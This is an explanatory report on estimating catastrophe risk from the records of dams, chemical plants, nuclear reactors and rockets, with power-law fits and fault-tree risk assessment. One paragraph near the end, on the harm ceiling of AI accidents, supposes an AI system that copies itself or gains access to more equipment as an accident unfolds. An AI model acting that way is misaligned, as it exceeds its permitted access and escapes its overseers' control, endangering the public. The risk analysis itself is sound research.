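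The deadliest dam failure on record also happened in China. In August 1975, a typhoon brought more than a year's rain to parts of Henan province within days, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with dozens of others. The official count is about 26,000 people drowned. Estimates that include the famine and disease that followed reach 171,000, and some go as high as 230,000. The Waterloo study's total for all large-reservoir failures between 1965 and 2020 is about 40,100 deaths, so it must use a figure near the low end for Banqiao. Using 171,000 instead would make the total more than four times as large, so the average severity of dam failures over this period depends mainly on which Banqiao estimate is used.

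It can be hard to attribute deaths to a dam failure, as in Derna, Libya, where two dams above the city collapsed during a storm in September 2023. *Aging dams, political instability, poor human decisions and climate change* puts the deaths at over 11,000. By late 2023, the UN reported about 4,300 confirmed deaths and some 8,000 people missing. The dams had reportedly gone without maintenance since 2002, according to Scientific American's *Dams Worldwide Are at Risk of Catastrophic Failure*. But *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster* (2025) concludes that even sound dams would have offered little protection against so much water, although the collapse made the surge far more destructive. Some of the victims would therefore have died without any dam failure, but their number is unknown.

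### Chemical plants

Chemical plants have caused one disaster on the scale of Derna. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The company blames sabotage. The first official count was 2,259 deaths. The Indian government later paid compensation for about 5,300, and Amnesty International estimates more than 22,000, including people who died of their injuries over the following decades. As at Chernobyl, the toll depends on the period counted and which later illnesses are attributed to the accident.

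Europe began collecting accident reports after a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Under the EU directive named after the town, governments report major accidents to a database called eMARS. The directive covers roughly 12,000 sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, and governments have reported around 30 accidents a year, or about one per 400 site-years. An accident counts as major if, for example, it kills someone, sends six people on the site to hospital for at least a day or causes €2 million of damage there.

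The rate is much higher in American data. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program requires plants with large amounts of listed chemicals to report their accidents from the past five years. The agency counted about 1,500 accidents in 2004–2013 at some 12,500 facilities, or one per 80 facility-years. About 17,000 people were injured or sought treatment, most of them after one refinery fire in Richmond, California, and nearly 60 people died. In 2016–2020 there were about 100 accidents a year at 11,700 facilities, or one per 120 facility-years.

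The fivefold gap between the American and European rates is little evidence of whose plants are safer, because the two systems count accidents differently. The American programme counts any release from a listed process that causes an injury, an evacuation or significant damage, while eMARS sets minimum numbers for most of these. The lists of chemicals also omit some deadly hazards. The American programme does not cover ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

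A plant-year is also a poor unit of exposure. A refinery, a cold store that uses ammonia and a waterworks with tanks of chlorine each count as one facility, though they could cause vastly different amounts of harm. Plants leave the registers when they close or reduce their stocks, and an accident may be missing from the American data if the plant leaves before its next report. Outside the richer countries, there is often no public register. It can also be unclear whether a known disaster counts as a plant accident. The explosion that killed 78 people at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, China, in March 2019 belongs in any list, but some lists would leave out the explosions that killed 173 people in Tianjin in 2015 because they began in a port warehouse.

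Nobody can calculate a worldwide rate of chemical disasters per plant-year. The American figures in the table below cover accidents far smaller than Bhopal. The aviation row repeats figures from the previous section for comparison.

| Technology | Exposure | Accidents counted | Early rate | Late rate | Worst death toll | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial jets | 998 million departures, 1959–2025 | 645 fatal accidents | Above 35 per million departures (1959) | 0.11 per million (2016–2025) | 583 (Tenerife, 1977) | Good |
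| Nuclear power | About 20,600 reactor-years to 2025 | 6 core-damage accidents at 8 commercial reactors | 1 per 1,000 reactor-years (before 1990) | 1 per 15,500, with Fukushima as one (since 1990) | Chernobyl: about 30 at first, with projections from 4,000 to 93,000 | Major accidents well known, but very few and no official list |
| Large dams, without much of Asia | About 1.8 million dam-years, 1901–2018 | 275 failures | 8 per 10,000 dam-years (1901–1925) | 0.7 per 10,000 (2001–2018) | Banqiao: 26,000 to 230,000 | Fair, with most Chinese failures missing |
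| Chemical plants, US only | About 125,000 facility-years, 2004–2013 | About 1,500 reportable accidents | 1 per 80 facility-years (2004–2013) | 1 per 120 (2016–2020) | Bhopal: 2,259 to 22,000 (outside the US data) | Poor, with no worldwide count of plants |

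## Studies of why accident rates fall with experience

Accident rates for jets and large dams fell substantially during the twentieth century, and reactors probably became safer too. Learning from accidents is the obvious explanation, but airlines also bought better aircraft, governments tightened the rules, and some operators may have worked more slowly for a while after a disaster. A forecaster needs to know which of these mattered. If rates fall mainly because people study accidents, a technology with few accidents will not improve in the same way.

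### Airlines and railroads

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) followed 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An incident is an event that endangers a flight without causing serious injury or major damage. The study used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors fixed. Airlines with more accidents and incidents in the past three years later had only slightly fewer. One extra event in the previous year was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a 1% improvement on the average of about 4.

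Each extra year of an airline's age was associated with 0.215 fewer events. Older airlines may have learned from ordinary flying, or the dangerous airlines may have gone out of business before they got old.

The variety of causes behind an airline's past events mattered more than the number of events. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types and scored each airline on how evenly its past events were spread across them. Scores one standard deviation more even were associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 40% of the average. Once the regression included this score, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

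An airline executive gave an example of how accidents with varied causes might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Managers noticed that staff were rushing to keep departures on time only when they looked at both accidents. After a single accident, they could have blamed the pilot and looked no further. Variety in causes mainly benefited airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

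Dahlin and Baum (2007) studied accident costs at the largest American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001 in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*. They found that when a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours*, they list four ways a railroad can learn from failure. It can analyse its own accidents or, even if it has had none, copy what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new regulations.

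### Coal mines and rockets

The largest effect comes from coal mining. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined 20,864 American mines, which had 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. According to a summary from BYU, his university, a fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year.

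Madsen suggests that mines lose the memory of an accident as miners leave, since 37% of miners change jobs each year. If every miner is equally likely to leave, 40% of those who were there at the time of the accident remain after two years, and 10% after five.

The 85% reduction is small in absolute terms, because a typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years. Its chance of another within two years falls from about 0.8% to 0.1%. If all mines were equally dangerous and none learned from accidents, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years. Large mines have more accidents, so the actual number of repeats was probably higher, but the estimate may still rest on few events.

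Madsen also found that a fatal accident anywhere in the country made one at any other mine 2.5% to 3% less likely. The total effect is large, because American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year and 2.5% of 39 is about one. It is hard to believe that each fatal accident prevents another one every year, so the estimate may partly reflect general improvement in mining.

Mines may also become safer just by slowing down. The working paper *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. The paper values the lost output at 2.5 times the gain in safety.

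Only the study of rocket launches directly compares learning from failures with learning from successes. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used records of more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. It estimated how the chance of failure depended on each organisation's past failures and successes, and allowed the value of old experience to decay. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, half the knowledge from a failure would remain after about six years, and half the knowledge from a success after about eight months.

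Their main example is the space shuttle. Insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. Insulation that broke off during launch destroyed Columbia in 2003, and the investigation recommended 29 changes. Airlines seem to behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* found that in 1990–2007 airlines improved after accidents and after near-misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near-misses without clear warning signs.

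### Learning in random numbers

The finding that failures teach more than successes could come from a flaw in the usual method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on simulated data in which each attempt failed at random 1% of the time, so no learning was possible. The regression still showed strong learning from failure far more often than would be expected by chance.

Even when the true risk never changes, a regression on the numbers of past successes and failures will estimate that successes raise the risk and failures lower it. Between one failure and the next, the failure count stays the same while the success count climbs, so each failure comes when the success count is at its highest for that stretch. The regression therefore links successes to higher risk, and because the true risk is constant, it has to offset this by giving past failures a protective effect.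 Anyone who trusted these estimates would conclude that people learn from failures and grow complacent after successes, which is almost exactly what the launch study concluded. Running totals also drift over time, which makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

The paper then applied the usual method to more than 40,000 American liver transplants and again found learning from failure, but the effect was only half as large as in random data. A better test is whether a death within a day of one transplant makes a death after the next transplant at the same hospital less likely. Across about 111,600 transplants, a death after the next transplant was instead 0.74 percentage points more likely, on a base rate of about 1.1%.

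The paper lists the airline, railroad and launch studies among those that used similar methods. It did not rerun them and acknowledges that their extra controls may have reduced the problem. The airline study is probably the least affected because it counted only the last three years of events, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends. The coal-mine study is not on the list, and a flaw in running totals would not easily produce the effect it found, which fades after two years. The launch study is the most vulnerable to the flaw, and it is also the main evidence that failures teach more than successes. A study of heart surgeons on the same list found the opposite, that surgeons improved with their own successes and got worse after their own failures. The flaw biases results in the opposite direction, so it cannot explain that finding.

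The launch industry's overall record doesn't suggest much learning either. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organisations could still have been learning, because new rockets, which fail more often, keep entering service.

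### First flights and early boilers

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), NASA's Cross and Vesely reviewed launches from 1980 to 2017 and found that rockets had similarly high failure rates on their first and second flights. They traced 15 failures on those flights to particular parts, such as upper-stage engines and stage separation systems, and calculated a failure rate for each part. They estimated that a hypothetical two-stage rocket built from such parts would have a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight, or 9.0% if its solid boosters, upper-stage engines and steering system each already had the equivalent of five flights' experience.

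A new design therefore benefits from some of the past experience with its proven parts, but most of the extra risk remains. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the American government on space programmes, likewise found, from over 800 launches, that experience with a family of rockets is one of the strongest influences on reliability. Dams also fail most often when they are new.

Accident rates do not always fall with time alone. Boilers on American steamboats burst repeatedly in the early nineteenth century. In 1838 Congress required inspections but set no proper standard for them, and explosions continued to kill passengers. A second act, in 1852, required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and created a federal inspection service. Historians generally credit it with a marked fall in deaths, although the boilers of the Sultana exploded in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people.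 Engineers had understood much of the danger well before 1852, but the second act made boat owners respond to it.

### A learning curve with a floor

Romney Duffey, of Atomic Energy of Canada, and his co-author J. W. Saull argue that all such records follow one curve. They assume that the accident rate falls in proportion to how far it still is above some minimum. Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, gives the formula, which can be rearranged as

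λ = λm + (λ0 − λm) × e^(−3N)

Here λ is the current accident rate, λ0 is the rate at the start, λm is the minimum rate, and N is experience so far as a share of the most experience on record. The avoidable part of the rate, λ0 − λm, falls to 22% of its initial size halfway through the record (N = 0.5) and to 5% at the end. The 3 in the exponent comes from fitting about 800 data points that cover 200 years of mining injuries, oil spills, train derailments, heart operations and other harms.

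The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because each record is first rescaled by its own starting rate, minimum and total experience. Every record therefore starts at 1 and ends near 0, and only the shape in between tests the curve. The curve is also not universal. Duffey (2009) lists medical errors and ship losses as showing no significant learning, and ships were lost at a nearly constant rate of one per thousand ship-years in both 1800–1950 and 1972–1997.

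The minimum rate is doubtful too. Duffey puts it at about one event per 200,000 hours of experience, based partly on fatal airline accidents. If those are flight hours, the rate for jets is already roughly 100 times lower, since 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures at 2.4 hours per flight is about one per 22 million hours. There may be a minimum, but nobody can determine it from a rate that is still falling.

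### When use grows as fast as the rate falls

Suppose a technology's accident rate halves each time cumulative use doubles, and the rate is 1 in 100 after the first 1,000 flights.

| Cumulative flights | Rate at start and end | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 in 400 to 1 in 800 | 6.9 |

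The accident rate after x flights is 10/x, so each doubling of cumulative flights brings 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, expected accidents. If use doubles every year, cumulative use roughly doubles too, so each row of the table covers about one year. The accident rate then halves every year, while the number of accidents per year stays the same.

For other learning rates, each year's number of accidents is the previous year's multiplied by twice the share of the accident rate that remains after a doubling. If the rate falls by only 20% per doubling, accidents increase by a factor of 1.6 a year and are ten times as frequent after five years. If the rate has reached a floor, accidents double every year. The accident rate of jets fell much faster than in the table. Their cumulative departures grew by about 40% in 2016–2025. At the table's learning rate, this would have cut the average accident rate by about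 30% from the previous decade, but the rate fell by 60%.

### What learning needed

The industries that improved had many accidents and incidents to learn from. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, the nine largest American airlines each averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year in 1986–1996, so their safety staff always had a recent one to study. A single coal mine doesn't have such a steady supply, which may be why its staff forget earlier lessons. Regulators and outside investigators can pool the experience of a whole industry, but only if it has enough similar operators.

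Learning also required that people could find the causes of accidents and were willing to report them. Investigators could trace Columbia's loss to a piece of foam. Duffey attributes the lack of progress on medical errors partly to legal liability and patient confidentiality, which discourage openness. Blame also discourages reporting. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who interviewed executives about failures in their organisations. They guessed that 2% to 5% of failures truly deserved blame but that 70% to 90% were treated as if they did, and as a result many went unreported.

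Finally, someone had to be able to correct the design after each loss. NASA grounded the shuttles after Columbia and had the staff, money and time to make changes. Some people argue that an AI catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. If they are right, experience could make one less likely only through smaller accidents that come first, and the near-miss studies suggest that organisations often ignore those when nothing terrible happens.

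## Statistical fits to how severe disasters get

Accident rates fell with experience in several of the industries covered so far, but the accidents that still happen can be just as severe. The Banqiao collapse alone caused most of the deaths from large reservoir failures since 1965, so the number of failures in a typical year is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Researchers have therefore fitted curves to the sizes of past disasters, partly to estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record.

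### Averages that never settle

The most common curve is a power law:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^α

The left side is the chance that an accident causes a loss of at least S, in money or lives. C is a constant, and the tail exponent α sets how fast larger losses become rarer. Losses at least ten times as large are 100 times rarer when α is 2, 10 times rarer when α is 1, and only 3.5 times rarer when α is 0.55.

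If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. To see why, suppose accidents are sorted into size classes, each covering losses twice as large as the class before. When α is 2, each class has a quarter as many accidents as the one before, so it adds half as much to the total loss, and the total stays finite. When α is 1, each class has half as many accidents, each with twice the loss, so every class adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. When α is 0.55, each class adds 37% more than the one before, so the total grows even faster.

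Any real record has a finite average, but when α is below 1, that average keeps rising as the record grows, because sooner or later a new accident costs more than all the earlier ones together. When α is 0.55, a record with ten times as many accidents typically has an average about 6.6 times as high.

### Nuclear losses and the cascade model

In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2018, first appeared in 2013), Sornette, Maillart and Kröger fitted a power law to 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 and found an α of 0.7 ± 0.1. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had collected the events from archives and press reports, including any that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage.

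The events became less frequent, falling from 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly above 2 a year afterwards, but the shape of the tail did not change detectably. Sornette and colleagues conclude that the industry got better at preventing accidents but not at containing them. But their test could easily have missed a change. They compared groups of 25 events, and the standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events, which is at least 0.14 here. A shift from 0.7 to 0.55 would have been indistinguishable from noise.

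They explain the heavy tail with a simple model of an accident that breaks through one safety barrier after another:

1. An initial failure causes some loss.
2. With probability β, the accident spreads to another stage. Otherwise it stops.
3. Each new stage adds Λ times the loss that the previous stage added.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the accident stops.

Suppose a fire does $1 million of damage in its first stage, has a 50% chance of spreading after each stage, and does four times as much damage in each new stage as in the one before. Half of such fires reach a total of $5 million, a quarter reach $21 million and an eighth reach $85 million. Each further stage roughly quadruples the total loss and halves the chance of reaching it, which gives a power law with an α of 0.5. In general, α = |ln β| / ln Λ, where β is the chance of spreading and Λ is the ratio of each stage's damage to the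 previous stage's. The formula holds only if Λ is above 1. If each stage adds less damage than the last, the total can never exceed a fixed maximum.

Sornette and colleagues fitted the model twice, once to the losses safety engineers predicted in the 1970s and once to the recorded losses.

| | β | Λ | α from the formula | Chance that a loss grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' predictions | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1 in 3 million |
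| Recorded losses | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1 in 40 |

The engineers put the chance that an accident stops at a given stage, 1 − β, at 10%, when the records imply 5%. They also underestimated the growth in losses at each stage by half. These errors are large, though hard to notice in any single barrier. The paper describes them as an underestimate of just 5% in β and Λ.

The model shows how a heavy tail could arise, but it doesn't show that nuclear accidents spread this way, because many combinations of β and Λ give the same α and many other processes also produce power laws.

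### Rarer accidents, heavier tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, extended the database to 174 events between 1946 and 2014. They counted property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims in 2013 dollars, and added $6 million for each death. With more data, they did find a change in the tail around 1980.

| Events costing over $20 million | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
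|---|---|---|
| Number | 44 | 59 |
| Median loss | $283 million | $77 million |
| Shape of the tail | Thin (exponential) | Power law, α about 0.55 |
| Costliest event | Rocky Flats, US, 1957: $8.2 billion | Fukushima, 2011: $166 billion |

The fitted rate of events also fell, from about 16 per 1,000 reactors per year in 1970 to between 2 and 3 in 2014. Most of the drop came around the time of Chernobyl, and the rate has been roughly stable since. The typical event became about 3.5 times cheaper, but Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all losses in the database.

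Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's response to Three Mile Island explains the change. Plants installed full control-room simulators, wrote new emergency instructions and built risk models of their own reactors, which may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. They also acknowledge that the industry may have reported more small events after 1979, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

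Their forecasts, made in April 2015, gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, Chernobyl within 27 and Fukushima within 50. These figures use the highest accident rate they considered and an even heavier tail for the largest losses, with an α of 0.4. With their lowest rate and an α of 0.55 throughout, the yearly chance of losses on the scale of Fukushima drops from 1.3% to 0.54%, and it takes about 130 years, rather than 50, for the chance to reach 50%. They call the uncertainty "tremendous".

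The ten-year forecast period ended in 2025. No reactor has suffered core damage since Fukushima, although the database also covers other kinds of costly accident. Even if no loss matched Three Mile Island's, that would be little evidence against a forecast that gave such a loss only a 50% chance.

### How far to trust α = 0.55

Both studies build on Sovacool's collection and have Sornette as an author, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Sornette and colleagues say the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Its larger version draws on English-language press reports and newspaper articles, which may be why North America appears to have three times as many costly events per reactor as Western Europe.

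The cost of deaths matters even more. The database puts Chernobyl's total cost at $32 billion, which covers at most 5,300 deaths at $6 million each. The 16,000 deaths projected across Europe would alone cost $96 billion. With Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths, the figure would be $558 billion, and Chernobyl would replace Fukushima as the costliest accident, at more than three times its cost.

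The exponent also depends on splitting the record at 1980. Wheatley and colleagues find that a single power law fits the whole period badly, and that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fits about as well as two power laws joined together. A statistical test supports the split (p = 0.015), but it overstates the evidence because the researchers had already noticed the change in a plot of the data.

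Later in 2015, Wheatley and Sornette's follow-up, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, raised the count to 184 events and again put Fukushima's share of the total at 60%. In a power law with α below 1, the largest event makes up very roughly 1 − α of the total, so a 60% share suggests an α of about 0.4.

The follow-up also tests whether the worst accidents are "dragon kings", meaning events so large that some separate mechanism must have produced them. If they are, even a heavy-tailed power law understates the danger. One of the tests detects no outliers when applied to the 20 largest releases of radiation but four when applied to the 15 largest. In simulations with samples of 30, false alarms occurred 30% to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 10%, when the true distribution had a moderately heavier tail than the test assumed. The four supposed outliers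 include Three Mile Island. Sornette and colleagues call its release of radioactive gases and iodine small, yet it ranks above Fukushima on the radiation scale.

### From 10,000 deaths to 80 million

A power law makes it easy to extrapolate to larger disasters. A global catastrophe, at 80 million deaths, is 8,000 times as large as a disaster that kills 10,000. If the power law has tail exponent α, a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people therefore has a (1/8,000)^α chance of killing at least 80 million.

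This is only an illustration, because the nuclear exponents describe losses in money and a global catastrophe is defined by deaths. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) gives exponents for deaths, from power laws fitted to disasters from 1900 to 2013. Its exponents are for the probability density, which makes them higher by 1 than the α used here. After subtracting 1, α is 0.81 for miscellaneous accidents, a category separate from transport and industrial accidents, and 0.48 for disasters of all kinds.

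| α | Where it comes from | Chance of reaching 80 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Largest nuclear losses, in money | 1 in 36 |
| 0.55 | Nuclear losses after 1980, in money | 1 in 140 (0.7%) |
| 0.7 | Older nuclear study, in money | 1 in 540 |
| 0.81 | Miscellaneous accidents, in deaths | 1 in 1,450 |
| 1 | For comparison | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 | For comparison | 1 in 64 million |

The nuclear estimates alone differ by a factor of 15. A forecast also requires the number of disasters that killed at least 10,000 people. Dams, chemical plants and reactors have caused between one and four of these since August 1975. Banqiao certainly counts, while Bhopal, Chernobyl and Derna count only under some estimates of their death tolls. If such disasters are as frequent over the next fifty years, the chance of a global catastrophe in that period is 0.7% to 3% with an α of 0.55, and 0.01% to 0.05% with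 an α of 1.

An exponent for monetary cost could make the estimate either too high or too low. Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) lists an α of 0.98 for the cost of hurricanes but 0.58 for their deaths. If the same holds for technology, deaths have a heavier tail than costs. But accidents also rank differently by cost than by deaths. In Wheatley and colleagues' database, Fukushima cost five times as much as Chernobyl, although Chernobyl's radiation killed far more people.

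### Ceilings

For most technologies, whatever turns a small disaster into a larger one can't keep working across an 8,000-fold increase in deaths, though the extrapolation assumes it does. Deaths in an airliner crash are limited by the number of people on board, and deaths in a dam failure by the number downstream. At Bhopal, 40 tonnes of gas killed at most about 22,000 people. At that rate, killing 80 million would take about 145,000 tonnes, released next to equally crowded neighbourhoods. In the cascade model, Λ drops below 1 once there is little left to burn, flood or leak, and the power law no longer holds beyond that point.

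Accident records rarely show how severe the worst possible accident would be. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) makes this point about epidemics, which cannot kill more people than are alive. The deadliest of the 72 epidemics it lists killed fewer than 150 million people, so the data would look the same with a limit of 7.7 billion deaths as with no limit. The paper's fitted tail exponent, α, is about 0.62, which implies an infinite average death toll. With the limit included, the average for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people is 20.1 million, still higher than the historical average of 13.9 million.

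The assumed maximum cost also largely determines the average cost of a nuclear accident. In Wheatley and colleagues' model, events costing over $20 million average $1.5 billion if none can be worse than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the maximum is ten times as high, and $20.5 billion if it is a hundred times as high. A hundred Fukushimas would cost about $17 trillion. They think an accident could cost that much if it made New York or Zurich uninhabitable.

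The ceiling on harm from an AI accident depends on what the system controls, since an AI system holds no stock of gas or water that would set a limit. A system that doses chlorine at a single waterworks can harm only the people who drink that water. If thousands of waterworks ran the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once, and the ceiling would be far higher. A system that could copy itself or gain access to more equipment would raise its own ceiling as the accident went on, more like an epidemic than a burst dam. A forecaster therefore can't infer AI's ceiling from the accident record of dams or chemical plants, and the choice between a low ceiling and none can matter more than the choice of α.

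### Wars, epidemics and human extinction

Wars and epidemics have no obvious limit on deaths short of the world's population, so they are the best test of whether a power law still fits the largest events. Hanson lists an exponent α of 0.41 for deaths in wars and in earthquakes, and 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles. If these power laws hold for the largest events, most of the expected deaths come from disasters that kill a large share of humanity.

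He then extends the curve for wars to human extinction in two ways. In the first, deaths follow the power law until nobody is left, and the chance of extinction is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. In the second, people differ in their ability to survive, so an event just strong enough to kill everyone in the first version kills only half. Hanson assumes that fewer than 100 survivors would be too few to recover, and an event would have to be about 66 million times as strong as that to leave so few, which lowers the chance to 1 in 500,000 a year. The 500-fold gap comes entirely from an assumption about survivors, and the war data provide no evidence about it. Hanson presents the power law as a reference case and warns that others dispute it.

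Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them as well as a power law does. On a log-normal curve, α rises with size instead of staying constant, so the largest events are rarer than a power law predicts. Corral's fitted α rises from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than about 360,000, and is above 1 for the very largest. But the 21 deadliest epidemics are too few to tell the two curves apart. A power law fits them as well as a log-normal does, and samples that Corral drew from a log-normal curve also looked like power laws at the top.

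The difference matters only beyond the range of the data. For an epidemic that has already killed 33,000 people, Corral's log-normal fit gives a 3% chance of reaching 80 million deaths and his power law gives 7%. The chances of reaching 8 billion are about 0.06% and 1.4%. A log-normal tail is therefore less reassuring than it seems, at least for a global catastrophe, and Corral stresses that the risk under a log-normal can be enormous. He also doubts the data, which include only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and omit at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

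*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) argues for a thinner tail for wars, using power laws fitted to the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. Fitting the deadliest 48% of years gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 8,000 a year, close to an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, while fitting only the deadliest 32 years gives about 1 in 110 billion. Grilo prefers the second figure because the deadliest years are the most relevant to extinction.

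Those 32 years are weaker evidence than 32 separate wars would be, because the deadliest came during the Thirty Years' War, in the first half of the seventeenth century, and successive years of one war are not independent. Those years also rank highest only after a correction for missing records. Without it, the deadliest years fall in the two world wars. The correction relies on guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, about what share of deaths was recorded. He called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess", and they imply multiplying the toll around 1630 by almost 12.

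## Risk estimates made in advance, compared with what happened

In the early 1970s, reactors of the types used in American power plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so engineers had no past disasters from which to estimate the risk. They instead estimated it from the failure rates of pumps and valves and the rate of human error. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, is the main alternative to accident counts for a technology with no disasters on record, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI. Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle can be used to test the method, because officials published risk figures for both before their worst accidents.

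### A fault tree with two pumps

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate requires all the failures below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one.

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the grid once every ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency cooling lines. Each line has a pump, which fails to start 1% of the time, and a generator, which fails 2% of the time.

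1. A line fails if its pump OR its generator fails, which has a probability of about 3%.
2. Cooling fails if the first line AND the second line fail, which has a probability of 3% × 3%, or 0.09%.
3. Core damage requires a grid failure AND a cooling failure, so its frequency is 0.1 a year × 0.09%, or about once in 11,000 years.

Step 2 assumes that the lines fail independently. *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment (Bartel, 2016), gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows the effect if one in ten line failures has a cause that disables every line.

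| Emergency lines | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Once in 11,000 years | Once in 2,700 years |
| Three | Once in 370,000 years | Once in 3,300 years |

Adding a third line cuts the reactor's risk by a factor of about 33 if the lines are independent, but by only about a fifth if some failures have a common cause. The share of failures with a common cause matters more here than the reliability of any one pump, and it is harder to measure because such failures are rare.

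### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission had tried to estimate accident probabilities before. In the 1950s some of the experts it consulted refused to give a figure, because they thought any number would encourage the belief that the probability could be calculated. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission blamed the contractor's errors on common-cause accidents, according to Bartel, and did not publish the report that needed the figures. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study.

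Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the *Reactor Safety Study*, which took three years and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the work, published the report in 1975 as WASH-1400. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to its summary, the study's probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way. The summary put the yearly chance that a nuclear accident would kill a given person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. The nuclear figures in its main comparisons covered only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers.

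After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not say whether the study's estimate of core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty. The study's team had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Some of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated risk of one kind of accident tenfold.

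The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, they would fail together 1 time in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

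The group still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give much confidence that the true risk was far below the upper limit implied by experience. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

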